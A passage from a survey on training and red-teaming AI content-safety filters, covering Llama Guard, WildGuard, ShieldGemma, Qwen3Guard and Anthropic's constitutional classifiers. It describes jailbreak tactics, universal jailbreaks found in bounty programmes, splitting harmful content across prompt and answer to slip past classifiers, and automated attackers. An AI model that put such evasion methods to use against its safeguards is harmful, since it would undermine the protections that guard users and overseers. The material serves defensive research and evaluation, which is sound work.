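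The table shows the classifier's AUPRC on live traffic. This score summarises the trade-off, across all thresholds, between the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful texts caught. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data | Hate | Hate, with domain training | Self-harm | Self-harm, with domain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.063 | 0.281 |
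| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.086 | 0.296 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.632 |

Labelled live traffic helped by far the most. The synthetic examples gave a useful improvement on hate but did little for self-harm, and domain training mattered mainly when OpenAI had no labelled traffic. A classifier trained only on public data did poorly on what people typed into a language model, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to reuse public hate speech data.

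### Putting the policy in the prompt

OpenAI's classifier learned its annotators' rules only from their labels, so changing a rule meant labelling new examples and retraining. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, takes the rules as part of its input. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model with seven billion weights to follow an instruction with four parts: a list of numbered categories with descriptions, a statement of whether to judge the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. The probability of the first word serves as the score, so a developer can still set a threshold.

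Llama Guard judges the user and the chatbot separately, and Inan and colleagues believed this was new. In their example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives an unsafe answer by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. A hate speech classifier doesn't need this distinction because each post has one author. Inan and colleagues list other differences from moderating human posts, including the length and style of machine-written text and the wider range of harms. Their own list of harms had six categories, one of which covered both violence and hate.

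The training data came from people who had tried to provoke harmful behaviour from Anthropic's language models, in a collection that Anthropic published in 2022. Meta's researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They kept the first message of each conversation and discarded the rest.
2. They had one of Meta's own models write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing.
3. Meta's in-house red team labelled each message and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category.
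4. The researchers removed badly formatted examples, which left 13,997, and used three quarters of them for training.

Just over half of the messages were safe. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915, violence and hate for 1,750, and suicide or self-harm for only 89. Keeping only the first message also removed any attack that a person built up over several turns.

These examples are adversarial in a weaker sense than those of Vidgen and colleagues. Their writers were trying to defeat a chatbot, not a classifier, and nobody selected messages because Llama Guard got them wrong. The paper doesn't describe people attacking the finished filter and Meta then retraining it. Outside contractors did test Llama Guard, but the reason was the risk that someone might use it as a chatbot and get it to write harmful text.

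The researchers did find a new use for contrasting examples. They sometimes deleted from the instruction every category that a text violated and changed the label to "safe", so the same hateful message is unsafe under a policy that mentions hate and safe under one that doesn't. Unlike ordinary contrast pairs, these change the policy and keep the text the same, which teaches the model to follow the policy it is given.

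On Meta's own test messages, Llama Guard scored an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's classifier and 0.728 for Perspective. That comparison favours Llama Guard, which was trained on similar messages labelled under the same rules. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's classifier scored slightly higher, at 0.856 against 0.847 for Llama Guard. When the researchers added descriptions of OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each to the prompt, Llama Guard's score rose to 0.872 without retraining. Much of the apparent difference in quality between two filters can therefore come from the different rules they apply.

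### Jailbreaks taken from real users

Llama Guard's training messages were mostly direct requests. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI found that existing public filters handled such requests reasonably well but handled jailbreaks poorly. To fix this, they built a training set of 86,759 items for three tasks: detecting whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful, and whether the answer refuses the request. The third task helps measure excessive caution. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a computer program, both a helpful answer and a needless refusal are harmless, so a filter that only detects harm can't tell them apart.

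For the jailbreaks, the researchers started with two public collections of real conversations between users and chatbots. They used OpenAI's moderation classifier to pick out potentially harmful requests, and GPT-4 to separate what each user wanted from the tactic used to get it. A program then drew between two and seven of these tactics at random, and a language model used them to rewrite plain requests. The resulting attacks use real users' tactics in synthetic wording. Only 1,888 training prompts, about 2% of the items, came directly from the conversations.

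One weakness of this pipeline is its first step, which uses OpenAI's classifier. That classifier scored an F1 of 6.8 out of 100 on the adversarial prompts in WildGuard's own test. If it performed similarly on the real conversations, it missed many of the best-disguised jailbreaks, so their tactics never reached the pool.

The researchers applied the tactics to both harmful and harmless requests, producing almost 15,800 adversarial prompts of each kind. A classifier trained only on harmful jailbreaks could learn to flag anything that looks like a jailbreak. When trained on equal numbers of both, it has to classify prompts by what the user is asking for. Contrast pairs use the same reasoning, but here it applies to a whole style of writing.

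WildGuard also has a more direct connection with hate speech research. Some of its plain harmless prompts follow the categories of XSTest, which tests whether language models refuse safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Paul Röttger led both XSTest and HateCheck, which have a similar design. Bertie Vidgen also went on to lead a test for language models, SimpleSafetyTests, which Rao and colleagues used to evaluate WildGuard.

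WildGuard's development included something close to one round of adversarial training. The researchers trained an early version and found that it often misjudged answers that complied with a request but added warnings. GPT-4 then wrote more answers of that type for the final training set. It also checked most of the synthetic labels. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority vote of human annotators on 92% of prompts but only 82% of answers.

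The researchers retrained the classifier without each source of data in turn to see what it contributed. Without the synthetic jailbreaks, F1 on adversarial prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. Removing the 1,888 prompts from real conversations barely affected that score but lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test made up of real users' prompts. That is a large effect for such a small share of the data, and it agrees with OpenAI's experience that real traffic is hard to replace.

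In a simulated chat service, adding WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreaks against one language model from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%. But the test prompts came from the same rewriting procedure as the training data, so the result measures how well WildGuard handles familiar kinds of attack.

### Generated questions and human labels

For ShieldGemma, released in July 2024, Google used mostly machine-written data but had people label it. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), a language model first listed sensitive topics and subtopics, along with uses such as an email or a report. It then wrote prompts for combinations of these, for instance a request from a British restaurant worker for a report that stereotypes head chefs. Google generated 50,000 prompts and 50,000 pairs of prompts and answers. To produce another 20,000 examples, one model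 suggested ways to make the existing ones harder or more varied, and a second model followed the suggestions. Google then added 14,000 conversations published by Anthropic, bringing the pool to about 134,000 examples.

Labelling all of them would have been expensive, and many were easy or repetitive. The team chose 15,000 with a method that balances uncertainty and variety:

1. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers, and an algorithm grouped texts with similar numbers into clusters.
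2. An older Google model estimated the probability $p$ that each text broke a rule.
3. The team selected the texts with the smallest $|p-0.5|$, about which the older model was least certain. It also kept 10% of the texts about which the model was confident, in case that confidence was misplaced.
4. It took texts from each cluster in turn until it had enough.

Three people then rated each text, and the majority decided the label. The team used 10,500 examples for training, the same number used to train Llama Guard, and the rest for testing. Hate was the largest harmful category in the test set, with 895 examples.

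This selection resembles OpenAI's active learning, except that the texts came from a language model rather than from users. It also resembles an adversarial round, since it favours cases that are difficult for a model. But the older model was not trained as a filter, so its uncertainty is only a rough guide to where ShieldGemma would fail.

After labelling, Google used a language model to create fairness variants by replacing words that name an identity, such as "male" or "Japanese", with others from the same category while preserving the rest of the meaning. People removed bad results, and the remaining variants kept the original label. HateCheck had already used this substitution to test classifiers, and ShieldGemma used it to create training data. Unlike contrast pairs, these variants train the classifier to give the same label when only the identity changes. However, Google warns that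 ShieldGemma may still label such texts differently.

Like Llama Guard, ShieldGemma receives a written rule with each text, but it considers one type of harm at a time and answers "Yes" or "No". Google converts the answer into a score with

$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

where $LL$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word, and $T$ and $\alpha$ are settings. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the values used in Google's tests, the score is just the share of "Yes" in the two probabilities. If the model gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the score is 0.75. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 would pull it towards the middle, to 0.70. The highest score among the types of harm becomes the overall score. Google acknowledges that the model may be too cautious and recommends that developers adjust the threshold.

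### What survived from the hate speech work

| Filter | Training examples | Source of difficult cases | Taken from hate speech research | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | About 219,000 in its fullest experiment | Live traffic, staff attacks, templates | Hate categories, repeated retraining, contrast pairs | Active learning on a language model's own traffic |
| Llama Guard | About 10,500 | Messages written to provoke Anthropic's models | Human-written attacks, expert labels | Policy in the prompt, separate judgment of answers |
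| WildGuard | 86,759 | Tactics from real users, combined by a program | Harmless lookalikes, one round of error analysis | Harmless jailbreaks, detection of refusals |
| ShieldGemma | 10,500, plus identity variants | Generated prompts about which a model was uncertain | Identity swaps, human labels | Mostly generated text, selected before labelling |

The developers of these filters mostly didn't repeat the cycle of attacking a filter and retraining it. OpenAI came closest, and Markov and colleagues wrote that red teaming would bring more improvement if the company could do it regularly and at scale. The papers on the other three filters describe at most one correction based on attacks. Skipping further rounds may have mattered less than it seems, since a single well-designed batch of examples produced most of the gain in the hate speech experiments. Still, the success or failure of these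 filters is weak evidence about whether repeated attack and retraining works.

The filters also share some of their sources. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma all used conversations that Anthropic had published, and WildGuard's tactics came from chats selected with OpenAI's classifier. Gaps in one company's data could therefore reappear in another company's filter.

### The filters of 2025 and 2026

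All four systems are now outdated in performance, though developers still build on their designs. Meta extended Llama Guard to eight languages in its third version, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion weights and checks images as well as text (Hugging Face, 2025). It was still the current version in mid-2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Google's second ShieldGemma handles only images, and Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page still lists the 2024 models for text.

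The Chinese company Alibaba used far more training data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes filters for 119 languages and dialects, trained on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and many generated. Several language models voted on labels for unlabelled data, and their votes agreed well with a small set labelled by people. One version of the filter scores an answer token by token as the chatbot writes it.

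Qwen3Guard's training data also includes contrast pairs, such as a question about making a bomb alongside one about making a cake. These stop the model from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger, but they don't stop it from treating "bomb" as one. Separately, the model that generated the prompts was told to include particular dangerous words in the unsafe ones. WildGuard's harmless prompts about killing computer processes address the harder problem of alarming words used innocently.

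A more original step was to add a third label, "controversial", for texts whose status depends on the policy. The developers split the data in two and trained two models on each half, a lenient one with extra safe examples and a strict one with extra unsafe examples. They then ran each pair on the other half and marked a text as controversial when the two models disagreed. Users of the filter can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

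Qwen3Guard's choice of modes complicates comparisons with other filters. The report gives the largest Qwen3Guard an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests of prompts, ahead of 85.8 for WildGuard, 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But that average uses the better mode's score on each test. Either mode alone averages about 86, level with WildGuard, a model from the previous year. Scores on public tests are also weak evidence of how well a filter handles new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten filters, including Qwen3Guard, all did worse on newly written prompts.

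OpenAI took Llama Guard's idea of putting the policy in the prompt much further. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that reason in writing about a developer's policy before they reach a decision. They are public versions of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. People's labels therefore still matter, but they are now used to train the model to apply policies in general. If the filter makes a mistake, a developer can rewrite the policy instead of collecting examples and retraining.

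For some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power OpenAI used. To limit this, in areas such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small classifiers like the one Markov and colleagues built, set to miss little. It passes only the texts they flag to Safety Reasoner.

Models that classify text by reading the rules also make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger public model did so for 46.3% of texts and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than the public models. It recommends one for more complex risks, so reading the rules has so far supplemented training on examples without replacing it.

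*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a filter that ServiceNow, an American software company, trained entirely on synthetic data. About 328,000 examples carry two separate labels, one for whether the content is unsafe and one for whether the user is trying to manipulate the system. Either can be true without the other. Of the manipulative examples, 77% are also unsafe, whereas WildGuard's jailbreaks are evenly split between safe and unsafe. ServiceNow added typing errors, altered characters and paraphrases to the training texts to make the filter more robust, all perturbations familiar from hate speech research. Unlike any hate speech dataset, the training data also includes records of AI agents planning tasks and using software tools.

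Filters released in 2026 have tried to combine custom policies and reasoning with speed. NVIDIA's March filter judged prompts, images and answers (*Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, 2026). Its June successor, a fine-tuned version of one of Google's Gemma models, added reasoning and support for custom policies, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026). In July, researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group presented a filter that learns from written reasoning during training but outputs only labels in use, which avoids the delay of generating the reasoning. *DT-Guard* (2026) reports that this model, with four billion weights, outperformed filters twice its size. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter with 0.6 billion weights and a typical response time of 14 milliseconds, compared with 55 for NVIDIA's June model.

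Attackers that adapt to the filter have also returned, now as software. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs an evolving automated attacker with a filter and tests the attacks on current language models and on other filters such as Qwen3Guard. The harmful prompts used to train DARWIN's own filter come from WildJailbreak, a 2024 collection built with the same rewriting procedure as WildGuard's jailbreaks.

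## Constitutional classifiers and their red-team tests

Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma were tested mainly on fixed collections of prompts, so no attacker was adapting to the filter during the test. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its constitutional classifiers for thousands of hours and published the results. Those results are probably the best public evidence that trained filters can protect a language model against determined attackers.

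Sharma and colleagues took on a narrower task than general-purpose filtering. They wanted to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and above all to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. They reasoned that a novice building a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An attack that works only occasionally would be much less useful to them.

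### From written rules to training data

The 2025 pipeline starts from the written rules of the constitution. In the example Sharma and colleagues published, the harmful half is a short list about acquiring, producing and delivering chemical weapons. The much longer harmless half covers ordinary chemistry (such as how manufacturers make soap), ordinary subjects outside chemistry (such as gardening) and wrongdoing outside chemistry (such as counterfeiting money). This classifier isn't meant to stop counterfeiting, and listing it as harmless teaches the classifier to detect chemical weapons instead of wrongdoing in general.

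The developers turn these rules into training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training in refusing requests, writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers.
2. A language model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples, varies the instructions that precede the conversation, and recasts questions in the style of known jailbreaks. Each example keeps its label.
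4. A language model writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including attacks that extend over several turns.
5. The developers add harmless conversations collected from contractors and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole set.

Many of the attacks in the fourth step got harmful text out of a model without getting an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The programs that swapped synonyms in film reviews had a similar fault. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if the answer it produced overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer to the original question. They also added a roughly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples. The researchers left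 both out of a later version because the harmless questions resembled the forbidden categories too closely.

Attacks therefore contributed much less to these classifiers than to the hate speech classifiers. Vidgen and colleagues' whole dataset came from annotators trying to fool a classifier. In Anthropic's pipeline, most of the adversarial variety comes from rewriting ordinary examples in step 3.

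Harmless lookalikes mattered as much as they had for hate speech. Adding the data generated from the harmless half of the constitution improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. This is probably because developers set the classifier's threshold to keep false alarms below a limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a very high threshold to stay below that limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

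### Scoring an unfinished answer

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier receives the prompt inside a template with a question about whether the prompt is harmful, and its score comes from the probability of the next words, much as in Llama Guard. In the later version, both classifiers started from a model with no safety training. Models with safety training did worse as starting points, probably because they had already learned a broader notion of harm, for instance that any discussion of explosives is dangerous.

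The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to predict the label of the whole answer from the part written so far. A small extra layer produces a score after each token. For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

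Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens, and $p$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same logarithmic penalty as in ordinary fine-tuning. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from moving too far from ordinary language modelling, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

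Suppose a harmful answer has three tokens and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The penalties are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, or 2.41 in total. Most of this comes from the first token, so training pushes the classifier to recognise harm as early as possible.

Because a single high score stops the answer, what matters at each point is the highest score so far. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Training on the running maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token contributes to each correction. Sharma and colleagues blended the two quantities:

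$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'})+\omega\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z_\tau$ is the raw score at token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. The classifier thus learns from every token at first, and later from the quantity that decides whether the answer stops.

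A classifier could still flag a harmful answer too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 machine-written attacks, cutting each answer off where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the user would already have received something harmful.

### Two months of paid attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. About 800 people applied. A language model graded most applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and the researchers invited 405 people. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The researchers gave participants a description of the system and ten questions about weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten.

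The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. To get this figure, they divided the usage logs into periods of equal length and counted those in which a participant sent a query. They chose the period length that best fit the hours 69 participants reported. If those participants exaggerated, the estimate is too high.

A language model graded the answers by comparing them with a list of key facts. To make each list, the researchers took five answers from a model without safeguards, had a language model extract the important details by topic, and merged the results. A participant's answer passed if it covered at least half as many topics as the unguarded answers did on average. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once, which a real attacker could not do.

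Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 28 were invalid, off topic or replaced by a resubmission. None of the other 85 answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine answered more than six. No report answered more than five questions in the full detail of an unguarded model, though the most successful participant answered six across several reports. The questions varied greatly in difficulty, with four reports answering the hardest and more than 30 answering the easiest.

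Even the partial successes may be overstated. The researchers found that many high-scoring answers were long and general and gave no instructions that anyone could follow, so the attackers had exploited the grader more than the classifiers.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success. He argued that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The nine reports support his argument. Anthropic's choice makes sense if building a weapon takes many answers, but someone who needed only two or three answers wouldn't need a universal jailbreak.

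One red-team report appeared to contain answers to every question. The researchers traced this to a bug in the software around the classifiers. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked correctly, so testing it on stored texts would not have revealed the bug.

A much larger failure outside the classifiers came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been off for these chats for 11 months. Estimates of a classifier's robustness don't cover conversations that never reach it.

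Participants found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours of testing. If such discoveries occur at random and at a steady rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 1,600 hours. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

### What each filter contributed

Sharma and colleagues also tested a random tenth of the participants' queries on the model with different protections switched on. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from the unguarded model.

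| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse, stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The input classifier stopped six sevenths of those that remained, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. Together the two classifiers cut the attack success rate by a factor of 28.

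The figure in the first row is surprisingly low for a model with no safeguards. Participants had often altered a question so heavily to get it past the classifiers that even an unguarded model no longer gave a harmful answer. The 14% is also a poor estimate of how often safety training fails by itself, because someone attacking a model with only safety training wouldn't need to disguise questions so heavily. In a separate test with machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded against such a model, and 4.4% succeeded once classifiers were added. The comparison is therefore more useful for ranking the protections than for estimating how well any one of them works.

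### A week in public

In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues gave the public a week to test a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions. This time participants had to get the model to answer eight questions in order. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that the researchers judged borderline universal.

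One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is consistent with the earlier result, since it is well within the range that the bounty programme could not rule out. But it shows that "no universal jailbreak found" applied only to the effort spent, and that somewhat different conditions were enough to change the outcome.

The four successful participants needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The average participant spent about 11 hours on the demo, and the average active participant in the earlier programme spent about 26. Most people in both tests probably stopped well before anyone succeeded. Total hours can therefore be misleading, since 100 people working for 10 hours each are less likely to find a difficult jailbreak than 20 people working for 50 hours each.

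The winning answers were also less detailed than answers from an unguarded model, averaging about 4.8 points per question against 7.0, partly because participants moved on as soon as they passed. The automatic grader also mistakenly refused to mark about 1% of submissions, although most participants ran it again.

The demo was in some ways easier to attack than a live service would be. Attackers could check every answer with the grader, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live service, the company could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them.

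By May 2025 Anthropic was using constitutional classifiers to guard a deployed model. Anthropic says it supplements them with slower classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the fact, a standing bounty programme, outside firms that watch for jailbreaks on black markets, and manual checks on organisations that need unfiltered access. It also warns that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the demo and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be less robust.

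The case for the filters is that they made attacks much harder. Anthropic writes that when it first committed to this level of protection, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. With classifiers in place, the few people who succeeded were skilled and had an automatic grader to guide them, and they still worked for most of a week.

### Judging the question and answer together

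More testing showed that attackers could split up or disguise harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt, then scores the prompt and answer together as the answer grows, a small batch of tokens at a time.

In 2019, Dinan and colleagues found much the same thing with offensive chat messages. In both cases, people attacking a classifier exposed a limit that more training examples of the same kind would not have removed.

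The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers ran their existing type of input classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges. It replaced both the input and output classifiers but needed 50% more compute, because the old output classifier had used a smaller model.

To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about a third the size in front of the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, checking every exchange with the small one uses about 0.33 units per exchange, and checking a tenth of them with the large one adds an average of 0.10. The total is 0.43 units, of which the small classifier uses about 77%.

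The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A threefold saving came from a newer, more efficient version of the large classifier, so the two-stage design accounted for only part of the total.

### Using the model's own activations

The small classifier still had to process every conversation from scratch, although the guarded model had already done so to write its answer. A probe avoids this duplication. It takes the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token, and combines them into a score:

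$$p=\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The calculation is little more than one long weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with only four billion weights takes about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

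A probe this simple reacts to stray words, and one false reaction would interrupt the answer. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens during training. The smoothed score at token $t$ is

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k},\qquad M=16$$

They also changed the loss. Consider two answers that begin with the same harmless sentence, after which only one turns harmful. Under the ordinary loss, that opening sentence has a target of 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so training pushes its score towards 0.5 even though it contains nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position a weight that depends on its own score:

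$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

They set $\tau$, which controls how unequal the weights are, to 1. If a harmful answer has a smoothed score of −2 in its opening and 3 in its dangerous part, the weights are about 0.007 and 0.993. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, which suits a system where one flag stops everything that follows.

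The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than that classifier did.

Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely, and combining them brought less improvement. The researchers chose how much weight to give each using the same exchanges on which they then measured success, which normally makes a result look better than it is. This probably matters little here, since equal weights did almost as well.

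In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. The decision then depends on a blend of both raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newer design would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 design added 23.7% to the compute of the model it guarded. The newer design also refused less ordinary traffic. Anthropic argues that a probe is also harder to fool, because manipulating a model's internal activations is harder than manipulating the text it produces. That is plausible, but the red-team tests covered the whole system, so they don't show how much the probe contributed.

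### Counting serious weaknesses

Anthropic kept paying for attacks on its classifiers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the first of these later programmes, which tested an updated set of classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed. Cunningham and colleagues used bounty programmes to compare four systems. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This partly answers Willison's objection, because an attack no longer has to be universal to count.

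| System | Model guarded | Relative cost | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses | Per million queries | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
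| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The number of weaknesses found per query fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, while the cost fell by more than 96%. The drop in cost is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found only 21 weaknesses in total.

The confidence intervals in the table assume that every query has the same small, independent chance of revealing a weakness. The intervals for the first and last systems mostly overlap. A direct comparison is fairer than looking for overlap, but it also shows no clear difference. The last system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries, so if both were equally weak, it would have had at most one of their 14 discoveries about 15% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because the discoveries aren't independent, since a participant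 who finds one weakness can often find a similar one.

The difference is clearer when the three later systems are pooled. Red-teamers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries to these systems, against 13 in 695,000 to the separate classifiers. If the later systems were no better, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that judging whole exchanges helped, but the data can't show which of the three is the most robust.

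The tests also differed in a way unrelated to chance, because the systems guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, and the earlier comparison of components supports their view.

Changes to the bounty programme may have affected how many weaknesses participants found. Starting with the test of the two-stage cascade, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking lists, for practice. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material and larger prize should have led to more discoveries. The lower pay for partial success could have led to fewer, since an attack that answers six questions reveals a serious weakness but earned less than before. It's hard to say which effect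 was larger.

Comparisons between systems tested under the same rules are therefore the cleanest, but they are also the least conclusive. If the exchange classifier were no better than separate classifiers, there would still be about a 25% chance of a result at least as good as the one observed. For the comparison between the final system and the two-stage cascade, that chance is about 50%.

Discovery times are also inconclusive. Four of the 13 weaknesses in the first system were universal jailbreaks, which participants estimated took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours. Serious weaknesses in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find. The only serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

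Cunningham and colleagues point out that every other system's quickest discovery took less time. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The 30 hours are slightly below the two-stage cascade's average.

### Attackers with more help

For the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty participant found an attack that made the system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. They add in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, through substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say how many, how long it took or whether anyone later tried the same methods on the final system. The figure of five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries measures how the system held up against bounty participants, and more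 capable attackers got further.

Red teamers outside a bounty programme can get more information than bounty hunters do. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave testers from American and British government institutes direct access to classifier scores and kept in daily contact with them during critical periods. A bounty hunter usually learns only whether the system blocked an attempt, but a tester with the scores can tell whether a change has made an attack slightly more or less suspicious, and can improve it step by step. Real attackers wouldn't normally have the scores, so these tests are deliberately severe.

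Automation has since made strong attacks easier. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, describes Anvil, an automated red teamer that Anthropic built from Claude. The article reports that human testers in a later bounty programme for biology classifiers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions, with weaker ones for three others. In biology tests, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 combinations and equalled them in the other. A filter that withstands hundreds of hours of human testing may therefore still be vulnerable to automated attacks.

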